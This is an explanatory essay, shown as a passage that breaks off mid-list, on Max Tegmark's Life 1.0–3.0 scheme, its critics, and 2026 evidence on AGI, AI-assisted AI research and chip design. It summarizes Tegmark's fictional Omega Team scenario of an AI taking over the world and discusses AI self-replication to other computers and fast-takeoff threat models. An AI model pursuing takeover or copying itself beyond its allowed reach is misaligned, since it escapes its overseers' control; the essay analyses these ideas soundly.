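# Max Tegmark's Life 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0: stages of life's self-redesign

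## What are Life 1.0, Life 2.0 and Life 3.0?

Life 1.0, Life 2.0 and Life 3.0 are the physicist Max Tegmark's names for three stages in the development of life, which differ in how far a living thing can design itself. A bacterium (Life 1.0) designs neither its body nor its behaviour. A human (Life 2.0) designs much of its behaviour by learning, and Life 3.0 would design its body as well. Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the scheme in *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a popular book about what advanced AI could mean for humanity. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies.

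### A definition that leaves out cells

Tegmark defines life as "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate" in the part of his first chapter that Scientific American published as *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?* He deliberately keeps the definition broad, omitting the requirement in some definitions that life have cells, because it might rule out intelligent machines and extraterrestrial civilisations. In a 2017 interview for the American radio producer PRI, he explained that a person is a blob of quarks like every other object, so whatever is special about living things must lie in what they do.

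On this view, information is what replicates. When a bacterium copies its DNA, it arranges a second set of atoms in the same pattern as the first, without creating any new atoms. Tegmark then defines life more fully as a self-replicating system that processes information and whose information determines both its behaviour and the blueprints for its body.

Tegmark borrows the terms "hardware" and "software" from computing. Hardware is the matter a living thing is made of, such as a body, a brain or a chip. Software is the information, skills and algorithms it uses to decide what to do. A person's software includes the ability to recognise a friend's face, walk, do arithmetic and tell jokes. This split is open to doubt as biology, but the scheme depends on it.

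### The three stages

| Stage | Hardware | Software | Tegmark's example | Tegmark's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life 1.0 (biological) | evolves | evolves | a bacterium | about 4 billion years ago |
| Life 2.0 (cultural) | evolves | life designs much of it, by learning | humans | about 100,000 years ago |
| Life 3.0 (technological) | life designs it | life designs it | none yet in 2017 | possibly within the coming century |

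Many bacteria have a sensor for sugar and swim by spinning flagella, which work like propellers. A simple rule could connect the two: if the sensor reads lower than it did a couple of seconds ago, reverse the spin to change direction. A cell following this rule turns when it is heading away from sugar and keeps going when it is heading towards it. The cell never learned the rule and cannot change it, because its DNA fixes the rule along with the sensor and the flagella. Tegmark grants that a kind of learning did take place, but over many generations rather than in any one bacterium's lifetime. Natural selection kept the random mutations that helped the species consume sugar. Some of those mutations improved the flagella and others improved the rule, so both hardware and software evolved.

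French isn't encoded in anyone's DNA, so a pupil who chooses to learn it at school is, in Tegmark's terms, installing a software module, and could have installed Spanish instead. In *Life 3.0*, a podcast interview from Arizona State University's Ask Biologist, Tegmark gives himself as an example, saying that he grew up speaking Swedish and decided an English module would be nice to have. He writes that Life 2.0 designs its software, but the designer is often someone other than the learner, since family and teachers decide most of what a child learns and the child takes over the choosing gradually.

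The practical difference between Life 1.0 and Life 2.0 is how quickly they adapt. Bacteria that often meet antibiotics may evolve resistance, but this takes many generations, and no individual bacterium changes its behaviour. A girl who learns that she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once. Tegmark thinks the advantage is even greater for whole populations. Speech lets people share useful knowledge, which can then survive the person who first had it, and writing stores more than anyone could remember. Tegmark notes that human DNA has not changed dramatically in 50,000 years, while the information in brains, books and computers has grown enormously. He credits this cultural evolution with making humans the dominant species on Earth.

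Evolved bodies still limit what living things can do. No known living thing can live for a million years, memorise all of Wikipedia or travel through space without a spacecraft. Life 3.0 would escape such limits by redesigning its own hardware. Tegmark expects it to come from progress in AI, specifically from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any cognitive task at least as well as a human.

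### Why DNA cannot hold what an adult knows

Tegmark supports the distinction between Life 1.0 and Life 2.0 by calculating how much information human DNA stores. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole sequence holds 6.2 billion bits. At 8 bits per byte, that is about 0.8 gigabytes, which Tegmark rounds to one.

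Tegmark estimates that the brain stores 100 terabytes in its synapses, the connections between neurons. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* puts the number of connections at about 100 trillion, which matches Tegmark's figure if each stores one byte. The brain's 100 terabytes are about 125,000 times the 0.8 gigabytes in DNA. Rounding DNA up to one gigabyte gives the 100,000 he quotes.

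The DNA figure in this calculation is solid, but the brain figure is uncertain. AI Impacts (2015), a research project, traces the usual range of 10 to 100 terabytes to the assumption that each synapse stores one byte, which it calls simplistic. Under the same assumption, its own synapse count would give 180 to 320 terabytes. Popular Science's *The Human Brain Could Store 10 Times More Memories Than Previously Thought* reports an estimate of one petabyte (1,000 terabytes), which researchers at the Salk Institute in California based on models of rat neurons. The brain could therefore store anywhere from about 12,000 to more than a million times as much information as DNA. This uncertainty hardly matters for Tegmark's purpose, because even at the low end, DNA is far too small to specify what an adult's synapses store, so most of that information has to be acquired after birth.

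Tegmark slightly overstates his case when he calls it physically impossible for a baby to be born speaking perfect English and ready for college entrance exams. The 100 terabytes are the brain's total storage capacity, and English takes up only some of it. The plain text of a large dictionary, a grammar and a shelf of school textbooks would fit into a fraction of a gigabyte. The calculation rules out preloading everything an adult knows, but does not by itself rule out preloading one compact body of knowledge. A better explanation for why babies aren't born knowing a language is probably that languages change much faster than genes do.

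This calculation doesn't rule out important inborn traits. A short rule can produce a great deal of structure or behaviour, and the bacterium's rule for finding sugar fits into one sentence. A foal can stand within hours of birth, and human babies are born able to suck and cry. The capacity to learn a language can't itself come from lessons. Several hundred megabytes leave plenty of room for such traits.

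### Mice at 1.1, people at 2.1

Tegmark calls the boundaries between his stages "slightly fuzzy" and uses decimals for cases between them. Mice might count as Life 1.1, because they learn many things but, without language, most of what a mouse has learned is lost when it dies. Today's humans might count as Life 2.1, because they can make minor changes to their hardware, such as artificial teeth and knees, pacemakers and cochlear implants, but cannot grow ten times taller or acquire a brain a thousand times bigger.

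The physicist Brian Keating (2018), reviewing the book for *Physics Today* in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, listed the decimals among its minor irritations. He read them as a claim that life comes in endlessly many levels, and asked whether anything could separate Life 3.1 from Life 3.1415. Tegmark's wording answers most of this objection. He writes that you "might" classify mice as 1.1, right after conceding that the categories are fuzzy, and he gives no scale for measuring a second decimal place. The decimals are approximate, like the phrase "early teens". Keating could have objected instead that the two decimals measure different things, since mice get the extra tenth for learning, which changes their software, and humans get it for altering their hardware through surgery.

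Gene editing is the strongest candidate for having moved people past 2.1 since 2017, because it rewrites part of the body's blueprint, whereas a pacemaker only adds a component. In 2025 an infant with CPS1 deficiency, a rare and dangerous genetic disorder, received a base editor (a molecular tool that swaps single letters of DNA) made for that child's mutation. The child could then tolerate more protein on half the previous dose of medication, according to *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing*, though long-term safety needs further monitoring. Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* in June that Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University had used base editing on human embryos, altering a gene that affects cholesterol and another that affects fetal haemoglobin, sometimes both in one embryo. The team did not intend the embryos for pregnancy, and most were mosaics, meaning their DNA varied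 from cell to cell, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. Egli guesses that three to five genes per embryo may be the limit. Many human traits depend on hundreds or thousands of genes, so redesigning the body is still a long way off.

Brain implants have come further as products, and they are designed to do modest things. In March 2026 China approved the first one for commercial sale. It helps people with quadriplegia grasp objects through a glove, according to The Standard's *China approves market launch of brain computer interface medical device*. In November the US company Neuralink announced that it had permission for a late-stage trial of an implant that lets paralysed people control a computer. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that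 the implant does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech. Devices like these give back part of what injury or illness took away, as an artificial knee does, so calling humans Life 2.1 still seems about right.

### Thermostats, computer viruses and mules

Keating had a more basic objection, to the definition of life itself. He took it to cover anything that processes information and keeps that information's complexity after replication. He argued that an electronic thermostat should then qualify as alive, while a bacterium does not obviously qualify. He also called the definition narrow, whereas Tegmark calls it very broad. A thermostat does process information. It senses the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off, which is about as much processing as the bacterium's rule for sugar involves. But Keating's example ignores the replication requirement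 in his own paraphrase. A thermostat does not copy itself; a factory makes it from plans that the thermostat does not contain. The bacterium meets the requirement because it copies the DNA that specifies its sensor, its flagella and its rule.

Computer viruses are harder to classify. A computer virus is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and each copy can be as complex as the one before, so it is alive by Tegmark's short definition. It is not alive by his fuller one, because its code determines its behaviour but contains no blueprint for the hardware it runs on. Tegmark does not say which definition should take precedence. His wish not to limit life to familiar species favours the short one, but that definition counts some ordinary malware as living. The fuller one avoids that result, but it would also exclude an AI that could copy itself onto other people's computers and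 had no blueprint for building one.

Mules raise the opposite problem, because they are plainly alive but almost always sterile. One could reply that a mule's cells divide and copy their DNA, so the mule consists of replicating things even if it never has a foal. But that reply relies on cells, which Tegmark wanted to keep out of the definition. One could instead apply the definition to a process that runs through many organisms, which suits his word "process" quite well, but then the definition could no longer be used to tell whether any single animal is alive.

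Tegmark's definition of life is one of many. *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) collects 135, the earliest from 1855. One of them, "Life is replication plus metabolism", would exclude computer viruses and would still exclude mules, which are sterile. *Life's mechanism* (2020) notes that agreement is hard to reach partly because everyone is generalising from a single sample, life on Earth, which might not be typical. The same paper argues that awkward cases do not make definitions useless. A definition of "dog" can distinguish a dog from a grey wolf with high confidence, and few people ask more of it. Tegmark's definition meets that standard for bacteria and humans, the examples on which his first two stages rest. It is least clear how the definition applies to things made of code, which include most candidates for his third stage.

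## Why does Tegmark expect AGI to bring Life 3.0, and how near is it?

Tegmark's argument rests on four claims. Machines can match human intelligence. Machines that match it can design better AI, including better versions of themselves. The improved machines can redesign their hardware and make more of themselves. As of late 2026, the evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

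### Machines can match people

In *Life 3.0* Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, which leaves open what an intelligent thing is made of. He also claims that computation, and so intelligence, is substrate-independent, meaning that it does not depend on the particular material that carries it out. *Substrate-Independence* (Tegmark, 2017) compares computations to waves. A physicist can calculate how sound fades with distance or bends through a doorway without knowing what air is made of, because the wave equation needs only the wave's speed. Sound still needs some material to travel through, but most details of that material don't matter.

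Computation has this property because it can all be built from very simple parts. A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only when both are 1. Feeding one signal into both inputs flips it, which makes a NOT gate. A NAND gate followed by a NOT gate makes an AND gate, and a NAND gate with a NOT gate on each input makes an OR gate. With enough of these gates, an engineer can implement any fixed rule for turning one string of 0s and 1s into another, and the gates can be made from transistors, optical circuits or anything else that behaves the right way. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single universal machine can read a description of any other computing machine and reproduce its steps, so a phone with enough memory and time could run any program that a supercomputer runs.

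Tegmark also needs the premise that thinking is computation, which some critics of the comparison between brains and computers reject. In an interview for Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017), he described intelligence as information processing by elementary particles, and said that no law of physics rules out machines smarter than people in every way. If he is right, such machines are possible but not necessarily imminent. Turing's result sets no limit on time or memory, so a machine could match a brain in principle but be far too slow to be useful. Tegmark based his view of the timing on two trends. The price of computing had halved roughly every couple of years for over a century, and the list of things only people could do kept shrinking.

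That list is now short enough for one leading company to say that AGI has arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). This is stricter than Tegmark's definition because it requires AI to outperform people rather than match them, but looser because it covers only most paid work rather than nearly every cognitive task.

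Others dispute the claim. Independent researchers and benchmark creators warned that Astra's record scores relied on heavily tuned prompts, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, still called AGI a long-term goal and said its exact definition was unsettled, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

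OpenAI's own measurements also show uneven ability. Its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and succeed at 79% of checks on training runs. But they fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Whether this counts against calling them AGI depends on which human Tegmark has in mind. Most people would fail nearly all of these tasks. The best models therefore have a good claim to be AGI if the standard is an ordinary person at a computer, though they are not yet AGI if it is a specialist in each field.

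### Machines that design AI can improve themselves

Tegmark pictures human abilities as a landscape and the ability of computers as water rising over it. The water covered arithmetic and chess long ago. The level that matters most to him is the one at which machines can design AI, because from then on machines, rather than people, drive the rise. This loop, in which each AI helps build a better one, is called recursive self-improvement.

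The book opens with a 19-page story about such a loop. A small group called the Omega Team secretly builds an AI that specialises in programming AI systems. According to the economist Robin Hanson's summary in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, the AI starts out worse than people at this task but surpasses them after redesigning its software four times within five hours. Five hours later it can do half the jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, well enough to earn money. Within three days it is making world-class animated films. Over the following months the team uses it to take over the news media, education and finally the world, while no rival comes close. The AI could have progressed faster, but the team was careful to keep it under control.

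AI now does much of the work of building AI, but nothing on that timescale has happened. Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), and people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International. But the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September.

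In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. His remark and the October finding can both be true. AI may be doing much of the work that keeps progress at its usual rate, and more frequent releases don't mean that each model improves on the last by as much. On whether progress has sped up, the report deserves more weight, because it was a formal assessment and he gave no measurement. On 27 November, Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, had reported Kavukcuoglu as saying that agents now controlled part of the lab's computing budget and chose experiments for the next Gemini model, but insisting that full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

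OpenAI describes a similar division of labour and expects it to change soon. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and the company cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures.

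One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose AI does half of a project a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505 of the original time, so it goes not quite twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the project goes about nine times faster. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies the law to AI and identifies open-ended research, which agents do poorly, as one candidate for the slow part. It leaves open whether recursive self-improvement needs that kind of research. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI automates every task that anyone can specify, because the work between those tasks is hard to write down. He points to software engineering,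 where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster.

This is good evidence that the loop still includes people. It's weaker evidence about what would happen without them, because Tegmark predicts an intelligence explosion only once machines can design AI by themselves.

### Improved machines can redesign their hardware

Life 3.0 would have to design its own hardware, and AI has begun to help design the chips it runs on. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had improved Google's chip design, its data centres and the training of AI models, including those behind AlphaEvolve, according to Sacra's *Automating research feedback loops*. The strongest example so far came in November 2026, when OpenAI described its work with the chip company AMD. According to *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the models rewrote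 parts of the code that defines how a circuit calculates and moves data. Standard design software from Synopsys then checked that the circuit behaved as before. The changes improved parts of AMD's flagship graphics processor by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area.

AMD's engineers had already refined those circuits for years, which makes the gain more impressive. AMD has included some of the changes in a chip design it recently sent for manufacture. OpenAI says that about a year of engineering was done in under five months, and *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) also reported this. But the 14% does not mean the processor runs 14% faster. OpenAI has not said how the figure divides among power, performance and area, and AMD has not confirmed which products will use the changes.

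The models improved a design that people had commissioned and largely written. AMD decided what kind of chip to make and which changes to accept. People do a far larger share of the physical work that follows. Chip factories are highly automated, but people build, supply and repair them, and a finished design takes months to become a working chip. People also build the data centres and connect them to power. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas, according to Fried, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

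These delays matter for Tegmark's timeline. The Omega Team's AI could rewrite its software several times in an afternoon because it needed nothing new from the physical world. An AI upgrading its chips would have to wait for a factory to make them, then wait again to learn from the results. A superintelligence might shorten those waits, perhaps by running the factories itself, but no AI does so today.

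### Machines can make more of themselves

Tegmark's definition of life requires replication, which is easy for software. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, so copying it takes only storage and a network connection. Tegmark would count this as replication, because in his view life replicates information. Researchers test whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers without help, but even an agent that fully succeeded would have copied only software.

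A bacterium also builds the new cell that will carry its copied DNA, whereas a copied AI model needs a computer that somebody has already built. The available chips therefore limit how many copies can run at once. Running more would require new machines, which means mines, chip factories, data centres and power stations. An AI could copy itself thousands of times and still depend on people for all its hardware.

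Copying could still have large effects long before AI can build machines. Sensemaker's *After AGI* describes a Google DeepMind study, *From AGI to ASI*, which considers what follows if people can copy digital minds, speed them up, pause them and have them share experience. The study defines AGI as roughly matching a single person, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system, or group of systems, that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in almost every field. Many copies of an AGI working together might become ASI without designing a chip.

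### Hanson's objections

Hanson quotes Tegmark's statement that the book is about the arrival of Life 3.0 and replies, "Actually, its not." He argues that the book contains little about redesigning hardware and is really about AI that quickly redesigns its own software, a scenario some people call "foom". This is a fair description of the Omega story. Tegmark's best answer is his claim that a machine able to design AI could, "given enough time and resources", make itself as good as any other intelligence at any goal. That includes designing hardware, so software would come first and hardware would follow. The AMD work supports that order. But most of the difficulty is in getting the time and resources, and the spending on chips and data centres in 2026 supports Hanson's complaint that the book gives hardware too little attention.

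Hanson's review mainly criticizes the idea of one simple, powerful design. He reads Tegmark as expecting someone to find a general method that makes a computer more intelligent in the abstract, after which it needs only modest data and hardware to master any particular skill. Hanson replies that people don't learn this way, since students mostly pick up specific skills and are notoriously bad at applying them to new problems. The nearest precedent he can think of is the human ability to talk, reason and copy one another, and even that took roughly a million years to give people control of the world.

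Tegmark's best reply is that evolution worked under constraints that engineers can ignore. A brain has to assemble and repair itself, reproduce, and run on very little energy, so he suspects there are simpler ways to achieve human-level thinking. That is a good reason to doubt that the brain is the simplest possible design, but it doesn't show that anyone will find a simpler one quickly.

The 2026 evidence on this point is split. Faisal says Google DeepMind now relies on a single general-purpose algorithm for scientific work and products, where it used to keep separate teams for projects such as protein folding. That favours Tegmark, since one broad design can do many jobs. But such systems need enormous amounts of hardware, and OpenAI's agents are much better at some research tasks than others. Hanson was right to doubt that general ability would take few resources or apply evenly to every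 skill.

Hanson also doubts that the takeover would be fast or that one AI would end up in charge. He argues that technology has mostly improved gradually and that leading teams have usually had only modest leads, and he notes that Tegmark himself saw "fairly steady progress" in AI up to 2017. Tegmark gives three reasons for expecting a single dominant AI: a team that improved fast enough could outpace every rival, human societies have coordinated over ever larger distances, and a world with several superintelligences might be unstable. Hanson replies that the first reason doesn't show how likely such fast improvement is, and that the slow historical trend in the second hardly implies a sudden takeover by one AI. He finds no support for the third in how related systems have behaved so far.

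The book is more cautious here than the review suggests. Tegmark calls both the fast takeoff and the single winner matters of "major controversy", and devotes much of a chapter to slower and more evenly shared outcomes. He tells people who are sure that something won't happen to "be humble at this stage". He also accepts that rivals could catch up if the takeoff lasted decades.

So far the evidence favours Hanson on both points. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration, and Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week that OpenAI released Astra. Tegmark would also expect close competition during a slow takeoff, so it doesn't refute his claim about a fast one. But that claim most needed an argument, and he mostly offered reasons to keep an open mind about it. The rest of the review questions Tegmark's support for a ban on autonomous weapons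 and for a basic income, and discusses continuing evolution and the idea of AI as humanity's descendants.

### AGI could arrive without Life 3.0

AGI and Life 3.0 are different thresholds. AGI means matching human ability, but humans are still only Life 2.1 on Tegmark's scale, since general intelligence has not been enough to let them redesign their own bodies. An AGI could likewise do nearly every cognitive task as well as a person while running on rented chips that people designed, made and powered.

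Designing its own hardware would be easier for an AGI than it has been for humans, because engineers have the plans for every chip an AI runs on, while nobody has the plans for a human brain. AI is already improving some of those chip plans. To design all of its hardware, an AGI would have to make the choices that AMD's engineers still make. To reproduce as a bacterium does, it would also need factories and power stations that could run without people.

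## Does life divide into hardware and software, evolved and designed?

Tegmark's stages rely on distinguishing hardware from software, and what evolves from what is designed. The first distinction suits AI well because engineers build computers so that software can move from one machine to another. Nobody built brains that way, and critics doubt that either distinction fits the living things in his first two stages.

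### Brains have no program to copy out

Leonardo Impett reviewed *Life 3.0* for New Left Review in 2018. He traced the idea of life as information processing to the cybernetics of the late 1940s, a science of control in machines and animals that grew out of wartime research on radar and weapons. He objected that Tegmark treats the brain as equivalent to a present-day computer, and so sees in living things the same complete separation of hardware from software, even numbering his stages like software releases.

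Learning changes the brain physically. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a rule for how this happens, and The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) gives the popular version: "Neurons that fire together wire together." A pupil who learns French therefore ends up with different connections between neurons. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recalls that Karl Lashley removed pieces of rats' brains and found that the rats still remembered what they had learned. Hinton concludes that the brain spreads the memory of a skill over many of its parts. Since no two brains have the same wiring, a complete list of one pupil's connection strengths would be useless to another pupil's brain.

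Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" for this kind of computation in 2022. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) contrasts it with digital computing. Any suitable digital machine can run a given program or use a given set of weights, the numbers that an artificial neural network adjusts as it learns, so the knowledge survives when one machine breaks. A mortal computation relies on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware, such as its exact wiring. What it has learned works only on that hardware, so "it dies with the hardware".

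Kleiner points out that mortal computation can be read in two ways. On the milder reading, it is an ordinary computation that no outsider knows in full, so a brain does run something like software, but nobody can read it out. On the stronger reading, it depends on physical properties that no Turing machine has, so there is no program to find. Only the stronger reading threatens Tegmark's claim that intelligence doesn't depend on its material. Differences in wiring don't show that the stronger reading is right, because someone could in principle measure the wiring and simulate it.

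Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, leans towards the stronger view. He argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that a brain has no sharp boundary between "mindware" and "wetware". For example, Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products of their own metabolism. A perfect silicon replacement for such a neuron would need a silicon metabolism too. Seth also sees no reason for evolution to have separated the two. Computers need the separation to exchange programs, which brains never do, and maintaining it takes a lot of energy.

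This is a good argument against treating the brain as a digital computer, but a weaker one against Tegmark. Seth is arguing about consciousness, and he grants that it is reasonable to credit AI systems with some form of intelligence. Tegmark defines intelligence as only the ability to accomplish complex goals, and a machine wouldn't have to reproduce every spike of every neuron to do that.

The word "software" can also be useful for describing brains without naming a separate part of them. A child of Swedish parents who grows up in Colombia will speak Spanish, and "software" is a reasonable name for the difference made by upbringing. Joseph Henrich, a Harvard researcher on cultural evolution whose work raises problems for other parts of Tegmark's account, uses the same shorthand. In a public lecture, *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2016) said that people seem clever because they inherit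 solutions from their culture, and that "it's the software, not the hardware". The metaphor misleadingly suggests that somebody could copy the software out of a brain, but Life 2.0 requires only that learning can change behaviour much faster than evolution changes bodies, which is true.

Digital AI literally divides into hardware and software, though Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, notes that this separation requires a lot of energy and precise manufacturing. He suggests that machines that learn could give it up and use very low-power analogue hardware instead. Such an AI would save electricity but could no longer spread by copying a file. Tegmark's vocabulary therefore fits a digital Life 3.0 better than it fits bacteria or people.

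Impett also objects to Tegmark's inference from Turing's universal machine that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection". He replies that "universality and disembodiment are unrelated", and he is right about the logic. Turing's result is about running a program that someone supplies. It doesn't show how a machine could acquire a program that understands the world, which might take years of touching and moving things. But Impett also wrote that many researchers doubted whether a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter. That doubt has held up poorly, because language models that learned mostly from text, code and images now finish research tasks that would take a skilled person days. People with bodies wrote that text, though, so the models may have learned the results of physical experience without having any.

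### Know-how that nobody designed

Manioc, a starchy root that feeds many people in the tropics, contains enough cyanide to poison them. Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* (2016) describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon process it. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. A cook who only boiled the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent the vomiting, and would seem to have saved a lot of work, but her family would begin to show signs of chronic poisoning years or decades later.

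Henrich thinks no one worked that procedure out, which would have been hard to do. In his account, people copy those who are healthy and successful, usually without knowing which of their habits matter, and useful habits accumulate over generations, so the results only "appear 'designed'". Useful habits can also disappear without anyone choosing to give them up. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia, its people gradually lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing, and ended up with a toolkit of about 24 items. Henrich argues that they had too few people to learn from. He and Michael Muthukrishna tested the idea on 100 volunteers, who had to reproduce a picture in a complicated image editor and then pass on their results and written advice. Learners saw the work of either one predecessor or five. By the tenth round, everyone in the five-predecessor group was more skilled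 than anyone in the other group.

This is a problem for Tegmark because he describes Life 2.0 as designing its software. Richer's *Will AI create a new form of life?* (2021) also objects here, arguing that natural selection has no goals whereas designers do, and that Tegmark treats the two as the same sort of process. Manioc processing falls between selection and design. The cooks had goals, such as removing the bitterness, but preventing an illness that appears decades later may never have been anyone's goal.

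Researchers still dispute how much people need to understand a technique to improve it. In one experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues had chains of volunteers adjust weights on a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the volunteers' understanding of the physics didn't improve. Researchers in Gothenburg reran the task in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* and found that people brought general technical knowledge to it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* adds that copying without understanding works only while conditions stay the same, since someone whose usual materials run out needs to know why the old method worked. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found that reasoning mattered for producing innovations, but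 that groups made more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time.

*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* takes the most plausible position, which is that fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, produces things no single genius could invent. Even the paper clip and the dinner fork came after a series of worse versions. On this view, a finished technique evolves through small changes that people design.

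Tegmark's wording allows for some of this. He writes in one place that human software is "largely designed" and elsewhere that Life 2.0 "designs much of its software". The second is easier to defend, since people did design algebra and the rules of chess. He also refers to the "cultural evolution of our shared software", so he knows that the process has an evolutionary side. But he uses "design" both for deciding what to learn and for inventing what there is to learn. A Tukanoan mother decides that her daughter will learn to prepare manioc, but neither invented the method.

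"Learns" would be a better verb than "designs" for Life 2.0, and everything Tegmark says about its speed and flexibility would still be true. But the change causes a problem at the next stage, because his scheme makes Life 3.0 look like an extension of something people already do, from software to hardware. If people mostly learn software that evolved, then designing all of one's software would be new too, not just designing hardware. AI doesn't yet have fully designed software either. Engineers design the procedure by which a neural network learns, but that procedure sets the weights through a vast number of small corrections that no engineer chooses individually.

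### Animals with traditions and bacteria with memories

Other animals learn from one another too. In some groups of apes and dolphins, newcomers pick up tool use partly from older members, and *The fourth dimension of tool use* argues that the objects others leave behind help them learn. Tegmark rates mice at 1.1 partly because what a mouse learns mostly dies with it, which isn't true of a chimpanzee tradition. He could account for this by rating chimpanzees at 1.2 or 1.3, without changing anything else. He can still keep people in a stage of their own, because human culture accumulates. Each generation keeps earlier improvements and adds to them. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* describes this "ratchet effect" as one of the main things thought to separate people from apes that have culture.

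Foals, which can stand within hours of birth, raise a smaller problem. Tegmark counts walking as software, and he argues that because babies can't walk, read or sing at birth, "all this software gets programmed into your brain later" by learning. But a foal has almost no time to learn, so walking can be software that evolved. A skill that appears later isn't necessarily learned either, since babies' teeth also come through after birth without any learning. Tegmark needs to drop only the word "all", because the rest of his scheme already allows for inborn abilities. The phrase "much of its software" leaves room for them in people, and an animal that walks by instinct and later learns to recognise its owner fits Life 1.1.

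Bacteria are harder to fit into this division. When a virus attacks, some bacteria cut out a short piece of the virus's DNA and insert it into a stretch of their own DNA known as CRISPR. If the same virus returns, the cell makes RNA copies of the stored piece, and these guide a protein that finds the matching viral DNA and cuts it. (Researchers developed the gene-editing tools in the first section from this system.) The cell's descendants inherit the stored piece. An individual cell therefore changes how it responds to a virus after an attack, so Tegmark was wrong about these bacteria when he told Ask A Biologist that a bacterium "can't learn anything during its lifetime".

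Tegmark could rightly answer that this memory covers only one kind of event and that the system behind it evolved. Bacteria remain a fair example of life that learns very little. But they have no sensible place on his decimal scale. On his test of whether learning outlives the learner, these bacteria do better than mice. They also store what they learn in their DNA, which in his scheme holds the blueprint for the hardware.

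### Other ways to divide the history of life

Even if both distinctions held up, someone might divide life's history in a different place. Tim Tyler (2017), in *Max Tegmark's evolutionary classification scheme*, a post on his blog about cultural evolution, complained that Tegmark cited no earlier work and ignored the research on major evolutionary transitions. He also called the numbering "pseudoscientific" because it implies a settled order that scientists have not agreed on. Tyler was responding to the magazine excerpt, where a reader wouldn't expect many references. He later conceded in the comments that it is reasonable to classify living systems by how much intelligent design has gone into them, though he still considered "Life 3.0" a marketing gimmick.

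The main rival that Tyler had in mind comes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In 1995 they argued that life became more complex mostly through a small number of major transitions. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, sets out seven biological ones:

- self-copying molecules came together inside compartments;
- separate genes joined up into chromosomes;
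- DNA and proteins took over the work that RNA had done alone;
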